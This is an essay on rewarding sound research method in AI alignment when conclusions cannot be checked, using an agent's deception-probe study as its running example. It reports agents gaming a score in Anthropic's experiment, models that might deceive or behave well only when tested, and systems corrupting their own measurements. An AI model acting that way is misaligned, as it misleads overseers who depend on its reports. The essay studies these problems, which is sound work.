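# Rewarding sound research method when conclusions cannot be checked

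## Why some research conclusions cannot be checked

Process-based evaluation means judging research by how it was done, without waiting to see whether its conclusion turns out to be true. Scholars have always relied on it to some degree. Journal reviewers read a paper's methods because they can seldom repeat the experiment, and historians look at how a colleague used the archives because nobody can observe past events. The practice matters a good deal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because many alignment conclusions concern what a system will do in situations that no one can safely stage. AI agents (language models that work through a task by running code, searching and calling other software) now do part of this research. Developers train these agents on reward, so the agents will do more of whatever the developers reward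 in research.

### Training on reward

In reinforcement learning, or training on reward, an agent attempts a task many times, and an automatic test or a grader (a person or model) scores each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm uses only the score, so if guessing raises the score, the agent learns to guess.

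An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its steps, from the question to the written conclusion, and a developer can score different parts of it. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right or good, while a process reward depends on the steps, regardless of the result. Suppose an agent solving an equation makes two sign errors that cancel out, so it gets the correct answer. It would receive full marks under an outcome reward but lose marks for both errors under a process reward. Another attempt that reasoned well and made a mistake only in the last line would receive most of the credit under a process reward.

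A developer can easily compute an outcome reward when someone already knows the answer or can write a test for it, as in much of mathematics and programming. Without either, the developer has nothing to compute the reward from.

### An agent, a probe and a conclusion about lying

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out whether its new chat model will deceive people. The agent builds a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes and estimates whether the model is lying. Some days later, the agent reports that the model will not deceive its users once deployed.

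| Step in the agent's work | What another person can check beforehand |
|---|---|
| Collect dialogues in which the model lies or answers honestly, and label them | The dialogues and labels, by rereading them; whether "lying" is the right word for them is harder |
| Train the probe on part of the dialogues | The code, and whether the test dialogues stayed out of training |
| Measure the probe on the remaining dialogues | The scores, by running the test again |
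| Look for other features that could explain the scores | The tests the agent ran, though not the ones it never thought of |
| Run the probe on answers to ordinary requests and count the alarms | The count |
| Conclude that the model will not deceive its users once deployed | Nothing direct |

The scores are easy to check, because anyone with the data can recompute them, but they still need careful reading. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. The same probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive trajectories when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. An agent that reported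 only the AUROC would leave a reader far too confident in the probe.

It is harder to establish what the probe responds to. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took eight probes from earlier work and looked for features that tend to accompany truth and that a probe might pick up by mistake. One such feature is obedience. To test for it, they asked a model for the sum of 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer came in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so only the false answer followed the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on nearly 130,000 replies had scored 0.906 on an ordinary test of lies but scored 0.032 on this one, because it ranked almost every false answer as the more honest. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the stress tests.

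The same paper offers a new probe that passes all of them, which is progress, but the known confusions were deliberately removed from its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions remain, and they have some evidence. On another model, Gemma 4, one older probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for confusions but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instructions. So a grader can check whether the agent ruled out the explanations people have thought of so far.

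There is a worse problem with the labels. Alignment researchers worry about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has examples of this that they can label with confidence. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to affect what Alice believes. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a role. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the part of a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President, it lied in character and added stage directions about its posture. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes. When told that it was a different model, Qwen, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its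 false statements about itself were arguably sincere. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe that works on such cases might also work on strategic deception, but testing this would require the confidently labelled examples that are missing.

A model that meant to deceive later would have reason to behave well in tests before deployment. After deployment, detecting deception depends on users, but a user who believes a lie does not report it. A first year without reports of deception would therefore be consistent with either an honest model or one that deceives skillfully.

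### Fuzzy tasks and missing feedback

Much research goes through a stage when nobody can test its claims. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment differs because it lacks the usual way of getting past that stage. The paper places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack these criteria, and competent judges may disagree about how well someone has done them.

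Research conclusions are hard to check when the task is fuzzy, meaning nobody can write down an exact rule for the right answer, and human judgment on it is systematically wrong. Asking more people, or training on their approval, then reproduces the error. Fuzziness alone is no great obstacle, since people reliably label photographs that contain a bus without having an exact rule. Bowkis and colleagues place much of alignment research among the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Researchers cannot measure directly whether an advanced system is aligned, so they measure proxies such as its score on honesty tests, the readings of probes, and the behaviour of weaker models. Someone then has to judge how closely the proxy follows the property of interest. In the example, the inference from "the probe raised few alarms" to "the model will not deceive its users" depends entirely on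 that judgment.

A field can recover from poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on very little evidence, that a medium called the aether carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as the normal way science corrects itself, and note that it works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, a wrong conclusion may come to light only through the harm the research was supposed to prevent.

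Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on patients is most informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results. Capabilities research has tolerable options all along that range. An agent that learns to trade can start with pretend money and move on to real money, and a bad idea for improving a model eventually shows up when a benchmark score fails to rise. Griffin doubts that alignment research has comparable options. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that a team can try again after a failed training run, but may get no second try if its argument that a dangerous system is safe is flawed.

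How far these conclusions can be checked depends on whether models change gradually or abruptly, which neither side can settle yet. Bowkis and colleagues grant that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often write out what they intend to do. If each generation of models differs only a little from the one before, a wrong conclusion about one of them should still come to light through small harms, though late. If abilities jump, or a model learns to hide its intentions, the error may come to light only through a catastrophe, or never. Griffin names continuity as one of the disagreements on which the whole argument depends.

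### How much of alignment research is like this

Carlsmith sorts research into three domains by the means people have of evaluating it.

He calls the first "number go up", where the work succeeds if it improves a precise metric. Some alignment research has this form, and agents are already very good at it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But Anthropic had picked the problem because it has a single objective measure, and says most alignment problems are less neat. The best method produced no statistically significant gain when the company tried it on one of its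 production models. Some agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose that answer without consulting the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

A later experiment held up better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, as measured by public benchmarks. For all ten, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Partly in answer to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures so that they could test fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. Their approach still needs human judgment at an earlier point, because someone has to decide that the benchmark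 measures deception. Their example of a deception benchmark is MASK, the source of the secret service scenario above. Smith and colleagues found that larger and newer models mostly regard MASK's prompts as implausible.

Carlsmith's second domain is normal science, where researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. These questions are fuzzier, but researchers keep correcting their answers with new experiments and mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks humans have a good record at this. Much alignment work belongs in this domain, such as the finding that models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehave in unrelated ways.

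The third domain is conceptual research, where people have no experiments or proofs to rely on when they must judge the work, so they think, argue and come to a view. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. In alignment, he includes threat models, overall strategies and, at least in part, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Work belongs in this domain because of how it can be checked, regardless of how much abstract thought went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it because it made predictions that astronomers could test. People have a long record of unresolved disagreement in conceptual research.

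The agent's report on the probe involves all three kinds of research. The AUROC is a number that can go up. Finding out what the probe actually responds to is normal science. Inferring from that how the deployed model will behave is conceptual work, and this inference is what the company cares about.

Jan Leike of Anthropic is more hopeful. Looking back on 2025 in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike points out that researchers have already made progress measurable in several areas that once looked fuzzy. Leike proposes doing the same elsewhere by writing down criteria, letting agents optimise against them, and refining them whenever the agents find a loophole. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that alignment research as a whole cannot be checked, but it still leaves some conceptual work that cannot be. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little headway on hard fuzzy tasks despite working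 on them for much of the year.

### What "process" means

The word causes confusion, because writers use it for at least three things. It can mean the steps of the work: did the agent keep its test dialogues out of the training set? It can mean whoever or whatever produced the work, and how reliable that source is: have this agent's earlier findings held up? Carlsmith uses the word in this way. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still ask about the reputation of the professors who wrote it, and he calls that process-focused evaluation. Finally, it can mean an institution's procedures: did the company require a second team to sign off on the report? (Carlsmith folds some of this into his own sense, since he counts peer review of the textbook as well.)

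The three don't always go together. A reliable researcher is sometimes careless, and a report can pass through every office in a company without anyone rerunning the code. From here on, "process" means the steps of the work, because those are what a process reward scores.

### The argument for supervising steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the best-known case for rewarding sound research method in 2022 at Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They observe that people often trust a result without having seen results of the same kind. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists accept an age for the first stone tools because iron-bearing minerals in the surrounding sediment show the state of the earth's magnetic field when that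 layer formed. The engineers' conclusion was confirmed when the telescope unfolded, but nobody can confirm the age of the tools by watching them being made.

They draw two reasons from this to supervise steps. The first is that some of the most valuable uses of AI are tasks whose outcomes take decades to arrive, such as predicting a vaccine's long-term effects, choosing a policy or doing alignment research. Outcome data for such tasks are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. They propose breaking each long task into short ones that make sense by themselves, and having people demonstrate or judge each of those. To find out whether iron supplements help, for instance, a system would search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that fail, and combine the rest. The second reason is that an AI system optimised for a measured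 outcome has an incentive to corrupt the measurement, which becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more able. Not optimising for the outcome measure removes that danger, although an agent might also learn to game a score for its steps.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that, on any single metric, training a whole system for the final result will almost always beat training its parts separately, and that carefully structured systems lost in computer vision and language processing. Anthropic's experiment with the nine agents provides similar evidence on a small scale. The agents did much worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, from ideas to plan to code, than when the agents chose their own order of work. This is stronger evidence against dictating steps in advance than against judging them afterwards, but a strict grader could easily have the same effect as a fixed workflow.

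The examples also depend on earlier testing that alignment lacks. Engineers could test the telescope's parts on the ground, and geologists have checked magnetic dating against rocks dated by other means. They knew which steps to trust because those steps had led to true results elsewhere. No one has a set of past conclusions about strategic deception, known to be right or wrong, that could help them learn which steps in the agent's report deserve credit.

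The proposal to reward steps depends on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that graders find steps easier to judge than conclusions, so they agree more often and catch more errors. The second is that their judgments are correct, which requires them to recognise a sound method, meaning one whose conclusion is likely to be true if the researcher carried it out as described. Either claim could be true without the other. Ten graders might agree that the agent kept its test data separate and reported its AUROC correctly, but the probe might still be detecting obedience. The agent might also use a sound method that is too intricate for any of the graders to follow.

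## When judging the steps should tell us more than judging the conclusion

Suppose graders can tell sound methods from unsound ones, though imperfectly. How much they can learn about the conclusions from this depends on how often each kind of method leads to the truth, and whether it helps depends on whether they could have judged the conclusions just as well directly. A small probability model with invented numbers makes it easier to compare judging the steps with judging the conclusion.

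### A model of studies and graders

Suppose many studies each test a claim that has a 30% chance of being true before anyone looks at the evidence. For the agent in the example, the claim might be that its probe responds to lying itself. If the claim is true, a study finds support for it 80% of the time (its statistical power). If the claim is false, a sound study still finds support 5% of the time, and an unsound one 40%. An unsound study might fail to rule out that its probe detects only obedience.

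Among 1,000 sound studies, 300 test true claims, and 240 of those come out positive. The other 700 test false claims, and 35 of those come out positive. So 240 of the 275 positive results, or 87%, are true. Among 1,000 unsound studies, 240 positive results are true and 280 are false, so 46% are true. If half of all studies are sound, a reader who knows nothing about their methods should expect 60% of positive results to be true.

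Now add a grader who looks only at the methods, and who passes 80% of sound studies and 40% of unsound ones. Of the positive results that pass, 67% are true. This is a gain of seven percentage points, and it has a price, because the grader discards 40% of the true findings along with 56% of the false ones. Better graders gain more:

| Sound / unsound studies the grader passes | Passed positive results that are true | True findings that survive | Accuracy a direct judge needs to match this |
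|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% (no grader) | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% / 40% | 67% | 60% | 57% |
| 95% / 10% | 80% | 53% | 73% |
| 100% / 0% | 87% | 50% | 82% |

The last column is about a judge who ignores the methods and accepts or rejects each positive result by whether its conclusion seems true. If this judge is equally good at recognising true and false conclusions, they need to be right only 57% of the time to match the first grader, slightly better than tossing a coin.

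This is a low bar, so judging steps is not obviously better. If a direct judge had the first grader's skill, accepting 80% of true conclusions and 40% of false ones, 75% of the accepted results would be true, compared with 67% for the grader. Soundness is only indirect evidence of truth, so a person who is equally good at both tasks should judge the conclusion. Judging steps is better only when conclusions are a good deal harder to judge. That may well be the case in alignment, where human judgment on some questions is systematically wrong. If a judge were right 45% of the time, only 55% of the accepted results would be true, which is worse than having no judge at all.

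The two can be used together. If the 57% judge and the first grader both had to approve a result, and their mistakes were unrelated, 74% of approved results would be true.

The gain also depends on how often unsound methods produce false positives. If they did so in 10% of studies of false claims instead of 40%, the first grader would raise the share of true results only from 82% to 84%. People have to measure which rate is closer to that of real research.

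### What a grader has to know

Economists have studied the similar problem of how to pay a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. The employer sees the result, which depends partly on luck, and may also have another signal, such as a supervisor's impression. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström proved that using the extra signal, even a very noisy one, can make both sides better off exactly when it carries information about what the worker did beyond what the result shows.

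Let x be the result, y the signal and a the worker's action. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y, given a, factors into g(x, y) × h(x, a), because the only factor that depends on a doesn't include y. Holmström gives an insurance example in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). Suppose a customer's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect the size of the loss. The insurer can then learn something about the customer's care from the break-in, but nothing more from the size of the loss.

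This informativeness principle suggests that grading steps could be useful even if developers knew the truth about every claim. In the model above, sound and unsound studies each produce 240 true positives, so a reward based on outcomes would treat careful and careless work equally in those cases. Across all results, counting a negative result as the conclusion that the claim is false, sound studies are right 90.5% of the time and unsound ones 66%. Rewarding outcomes would therefore favour careful work in the long run, but grading the steps would add information about each study.

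The principle is reputed to be the most robust result in its field, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, but it does not apply directly to training. Holmström's proof assumes that the signal costs nothing and that the worker dislikes risk. Better information then helps because the employer can reward effort while exposing the worker to less luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk. The training algorithm does not treat an AI agent as disliking risk. Luck instead makes the reward noisier, so the algorithm needs more attempts to average it out. The principle also does not establish how valuable a signal is, which matters when experts have to read every step.

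Holmström's lecture also warns that strongly rewarding a task the employer can measure perfectly will draw a worker's time away from one that is hard to measure. If the two tasks compete directly and the employer can't measure the second at all, the employer should offer no incentive for either. The agent with the probe also has to divide its time between such tasks. A grader can easily confirm that the agent kept its test dialogues separate, but can hardly measure how hard the agent looked for explanations that nobody had thought of.

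Holmström's model also takes for granted that the employer knows how actions affect the signals. For organisation theorists this is a separate condition. William Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that managers can control work by its steps only if they understand how those steps produce results. Combining this with whether they can measure the results gives four cases:

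| | Managers understand how the work produces results | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure results** | Apollo moon programme: control steps or results | Fashion boutique: control results |
| **They cannot** | Tin-can factory: control steps | Research laboratory: neither |

In a tin-can factory, a manager who sees every machine and worker follow the right procedure knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write such a procedure for a fashion buyer, but the shop can judge the buyer's results by counting sales and markdowns. The Apollo programme could have judged either the steps or the result, and it used hundreds of ground controllers to watch the steps because a single failure would have been too serious. A company about to deploy a possibly deceptive model has the same reason to watch the steps, though it knows much less about which steps matter.

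The way Ouchi classifies research is awkward for the whole proposal. A laboratory cannot write rules that lead to discoveries, and it may wait fifty years to learn what a discovery was worth. In Ouchi's account, it relies instead on choosing people whose long training has given them the right values, and on ceremonies such as seminars and journal articles. This is a poor alternative for AI agents, because alignment researchers are trying to find out whether the agents' values can be trusted.

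But I think of this as a problem mainly for making discoveries, and less for checking them.

 

Researchers know why a probe's score means little if its test dialogues were also in the training set, and they can demonstrate this on data they make themselves. Much of the agent's report can therefore be judged by whether it followed sound steps. Nobody knows a procedure for having a good idea about deception, or for inferring the deployed model's behaviour from the agent's tests, so those steps are harder to judge.

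### Where a method gets its credentials

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) argued that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it, meaning its tendency to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable in this sense, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. A justified belief can still be false, because a reliable process sometimes errs. A grader who gives full marks to a careful study with a wrong conclusion is following the same principle.

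Goldman treats reasoning separately, since even perfect reasoning from false premises tends to give false conclusions. He asks only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true. The conclusion is justified only if the premises were justified too. The agent's statistics could be conditionally reliable and its conclusion still unjustified, because the labels on its dialogues are premises, and nobody is sure that they identify strategic deception.

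Goldman's theory is less helpful to someone who has to hand out rewards, because it allows a person to hold a justified belief without being able to tell that it is justified. A grader needs to be able to tell, as geologists could once they had checked magnetic dating against other methods. The model above assumed false-positive rates of 5% and 40%. A real field would have to estimate such rates through similar checks, so judging steps still depends on outcomes, although those outcomes can come from other studies.

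Goldman admits that his theory doesn't say precisely how similar those other studies have to be. "Training a probe" describes good and bad work alike, so we can learn little about any one study from its overall success rate. If the description is so detailed that it fits only the agent's study, the process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, because there is only one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* draws a related distinction between global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, and local reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. Probes can build up a record on scripted lies, but the company needs them to work on strategic deception.

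### Learning the value of steps from outcomes

If outcomes are needed anyway, a developer might wonder whether steps need grading at all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

Their method starts with a set of trajectories, each with a true total reward but no rewards for single steps. A developer splits the set in half. On the first half, the developer looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the known totals. The developer then uses this rule to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, and gives the result to any algorithm that learns from steps. For a given way of behaving, the error in its estimated value is at most a constant times

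H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of trajectories, M the number of candidate rules and δ the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage: how much more often the agent would take some action in some situation than the agent that gathered the data did. For a fixed error, doubling the number of steps multiplies the trajectories that this bound calls for by eight. That is expensive, but far better than exponential growth.

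The result is surprising because a rule could get every total right and still be wrong about the steps, giving too much credit early in a trajectory and too little later. The proof relies on many trajectories passing through the same intermediate situation, and on what follows depending only on that situation. If the early errors differed among those trajectories, the later errors could not cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong.

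For language models, the coverage assumption is demanding. If a situation includes everything that the model has written so far, hardly any two trajectories share one. Jia and colleagues note that at the level of single tokens, C then becomes a measure of how well the data cover whole trajectories, which can be exponentially worse. Other results show what can happen outside their assumptions:

- Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models chains in which each step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps. The trace of an early step in the final outcome then shrinks exponentially. If 85% of it survives each step, about 4% is left after twenty.
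- Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that gather their own data. Outcomes often suffice there as well, but the paper constructs a problem with only two steps in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.
- *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a milder gap for training a verifier. When no step in a chain is redundant, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

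In practice, a model can also learn to judge steps from outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a small model read a solution, mark each step as right or wrong, and predict whether the final answer was correct, but rewarded only the prediction. With 3,200 labelled solutions, the model's score for finding the first error in mathematical solutions rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On records of agents using tools, its accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues expect the method to weaken where the correctness of the steps only loosely determines the outcome, which is the case in much research.

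All of this work assumes that someone can supply true outcomes. For the claim that a model will not deceive its users once deployed, n is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee. A developer could use reviewers' approval as the outcome instead, but the learned step rewards would then predict approval. The reason to grade steps in research like this is that people may be able to judge them when nobody can supply the outcome. However, the step-based learner in the theorem's comparison also receives true step rewards, whereas human grades are limited by how well the graders know which steps matter.

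### Where the model breaks

The probability model treats soundness as a single property that a study either has or lacks. But a study may need every step to be right, and an average grade doesn't show whether every step is. Emadi gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct. On average 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all of them are is 37%.

The model also assumes that a study tests the claim people care about, whereas alignment studies test proxies. If a perfect grader passes the agent's study, its finding about the test requests is 87% likely to be true. If true findings of this sort carry over to deployment 70% of the time, the chance that this one is true and carries over is 61%. Checking the code more closely would not raise the 70%, which is itself a fuzzy judgment.

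Dividing the work into pieces does not remove such judgments. Bowkis and colleagues ask, for example, how relevant an experiment on one deliberately flawed model is to whether the next model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Experts may disagree about this even when they agree on everything the experimenters did. Dividing the work still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that holds in alignment.

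AI agents may also make mistakes that human graders would not think to look for. For example, an agent could name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the AI under study that it is being tested. The study could pass every step on a conventional checklist and still be unsound. Training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. In the model, this would raise the 40% pass rate for unsound studies, and the grader would be useless if that rate reached 80%.

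Even when every study is sound, their combined results can inspire too much confidence if they share an assumption that might be wrong. Two positive results from independent sound studies would raise confidence in a claim from 30% to 99%, and ten would make the odds about 470 billion to one. But suppose all ten studies assume that a probe trained on scripted lies also responds to strategic deception, that this assumption has an 80% chance of being right, and that the studies are uninformative if it is wrong. Ten positive results then make the claim almost certain if the assumption holds, and leave it at 30% if it fails. Confidence can reach at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, however many such studies the agents produce.

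That calculation leaves confidence in the assumption at 80% after the results arrive, which is not always right. A probe that cannot detect strategic deception might flag nothing in any test, so that all ten studies come out positive whether or not the claim is true. Ten positive results would then be suspicious, because ten sound studies of a true claim would all come out positive only 11% of the time. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the claim falls to 38%. If a wrong assumption instead made the results as random as coin tosses, ten positive results would be good evidence for the assumption, and confidence in the claim would rise to 99%. A reader therefore needs to know how the studies would fail as well as how likely they are to fail.

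Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to share more of them, since the agents may have the same weights, training data and reward model. Some links between papers are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be visible only across a larger group. A grader who reads one trajectory at a time is unlikely to notice them. Once someone identifies a shared assumption, testing it is worth more than repeating the studies that rest on it. In the example, raising confidence in the assumption from 80% to 95% would raise the ceiling from 0.86 to 0.965.

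## Approving the plan before the results are known

The methods of a finished study are hard to grade fairly because the reader already knows the results and usually can't tell which choices the researchers made before they saw the data. Preregistration addresses the second problem by having researchers commit to a written method before any results exist. Registered Reports, a stricter version, address both problems because reviewers also approve the method before there are results.

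### From a dated plan to a promise of publication

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypotheses, how much data they will collect, what they will exclude and how they will analyse the rest. They deposit this plan in a public registry, which dates and locks it, before collecting the data. Nobody has to approve the plan. Readers can later compare it with the paper to distinguish the tests the researchers had planned from patterns they found later.

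This matters because researchers who can choose among analyses afterwards will often find one that supports their claim. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If researchers try ten independent tests and report whichever one passes, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which is the rate for unsound studies in the model above. True claims would almost always pass too, so if 30% of claims are true to begin with, 52% of the positive results would be true, compared with 87% for a single planned test. The agent with the probe has many such choices, since it can move the alarm threshold or swap one set of ordinary requests for another until the alarms stop.

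The journal *Cortex* launched the Registered Report in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to the guide *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). The table shows how the format works and how a company might apply it to the probe.

| Step | In a journal | In the probe study |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 submission | Authors submit the question, the reasons for it, any preliminary evidence, and the full plan | The agent submits its labelled dialogues, probe design, alarm threshold and choice of test requests |
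| Stage 1 review | Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it | A reviewer asks for a test in which obedience and truth conflict |
| In-principle acceptance | The journal promises to publish whatever the results, if the authors follow the plan | The company promises to accept the report whether or not the probe raises alarms |
| The study itself | Authors may make only minor changes, with the editor's approval | The agent runs the probe on the test requests |
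| Stage 2 review | Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly | Reviewers check the threshold, the count and the wording of the conclusion |

Stage 1 reviewers can still get the design changed, while reviewers of an ordinary paper can only point out what went wrong. At Stage 2, they have to make a fuzzy judgment about whether the interpretation is responsible, but they could settle part of it early by asking what the agent would conclude if the probe raised no alarms. If the agent plans to conclude that the model will not deceive its users once deployed, reviewers can reject that inference before anyone has a reassuring result to defend.

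### How a known result sways the judge

Hiding the results protects reviewers from outcome bias, the tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this bias in 1988. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions in 15 cases and gave higher ratings to those that had succeeded. But each student saw the same decision with both a good and a bad outcome, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

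In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one outcome. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants read that he or his physician had chosen the operation and that it had succeeded or failed. They then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although everyone had the same facts about the risk. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who thought it shouldn't rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Telling reviewers to ignore the results is therefore unlikely to be enough.

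The bias probably affects peer review too. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent reviewers two versions of a forged manuscript that differed only in the results. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with positive results. An AI grader may show the same bias if its input includes the verdict on a conclusion.

Every group in both medical experiments learned the outcome, so the experiments show that outcomes shift people's ratings, but not that people rate decisions accurately without them. Hiding results can also hide faults in the research method, because a result sometimes reveals them. The test with square brackets, for instance, showed that a probe tracked obedience, which a reviewer might never have guessed from the plan. Researchers can recover some of this information by naming in advance a control test that the probe must pass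 before its other readings count.

### Evidence from journals and heart trials

If journals published every study and each had 80% statistical power, only about 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 randomly chosen psychology papers, but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 44% would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true, which is believable. The 96% figure is hard to explain without unpublished failures or flexible analyses, though some of the gap could come from researchers choosing Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

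The evidence for preregistration without review is weaker. In *Preregistration in practice*, Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with similar studies that were not preregistered. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, and found neither. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, which produce more positive results when claims are true. This increase might have hidden a fall in false positives, but that is speculation.

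In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to pick the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in almost half of the later trials.

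Kaplan and Irvin argue against several other explanations. For example, trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs did not face tougher competition. But registration coincided exactly with the change of period, so anything else that changed around 2000, such as a shortage of effective new drugs, might have contributed. Another weakness is that, by the paper's own dates, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so their researchers can't have registered them before they began, though they may have registered them before seeing the results.

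Some evidence suggests that Registered Reports produce fewer positive results without lowering the quality of the research. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals. Reviewers rated the methods before they read the results. Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, and substantially higher on the rigour of the methods and analysis. A later review, *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, reports that ratings of novelty and creativity did not differ, which should reassure people who fear that approving plans favours dull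 research.

The study was not a randomised experiment, so researchers might have saved their best designs for Registered Reports. The centre that ran the study also promotes the format. The raters judged rigour, and a study that looks rigorous can still reach a false conclusion.

### Departures from the plan

A plan constrains researchers only if someone compares it with what they did. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) did this in *Comparing dream to reality* for the articles that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They had to drop 11 of the 38 plans, four because they could not establish which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

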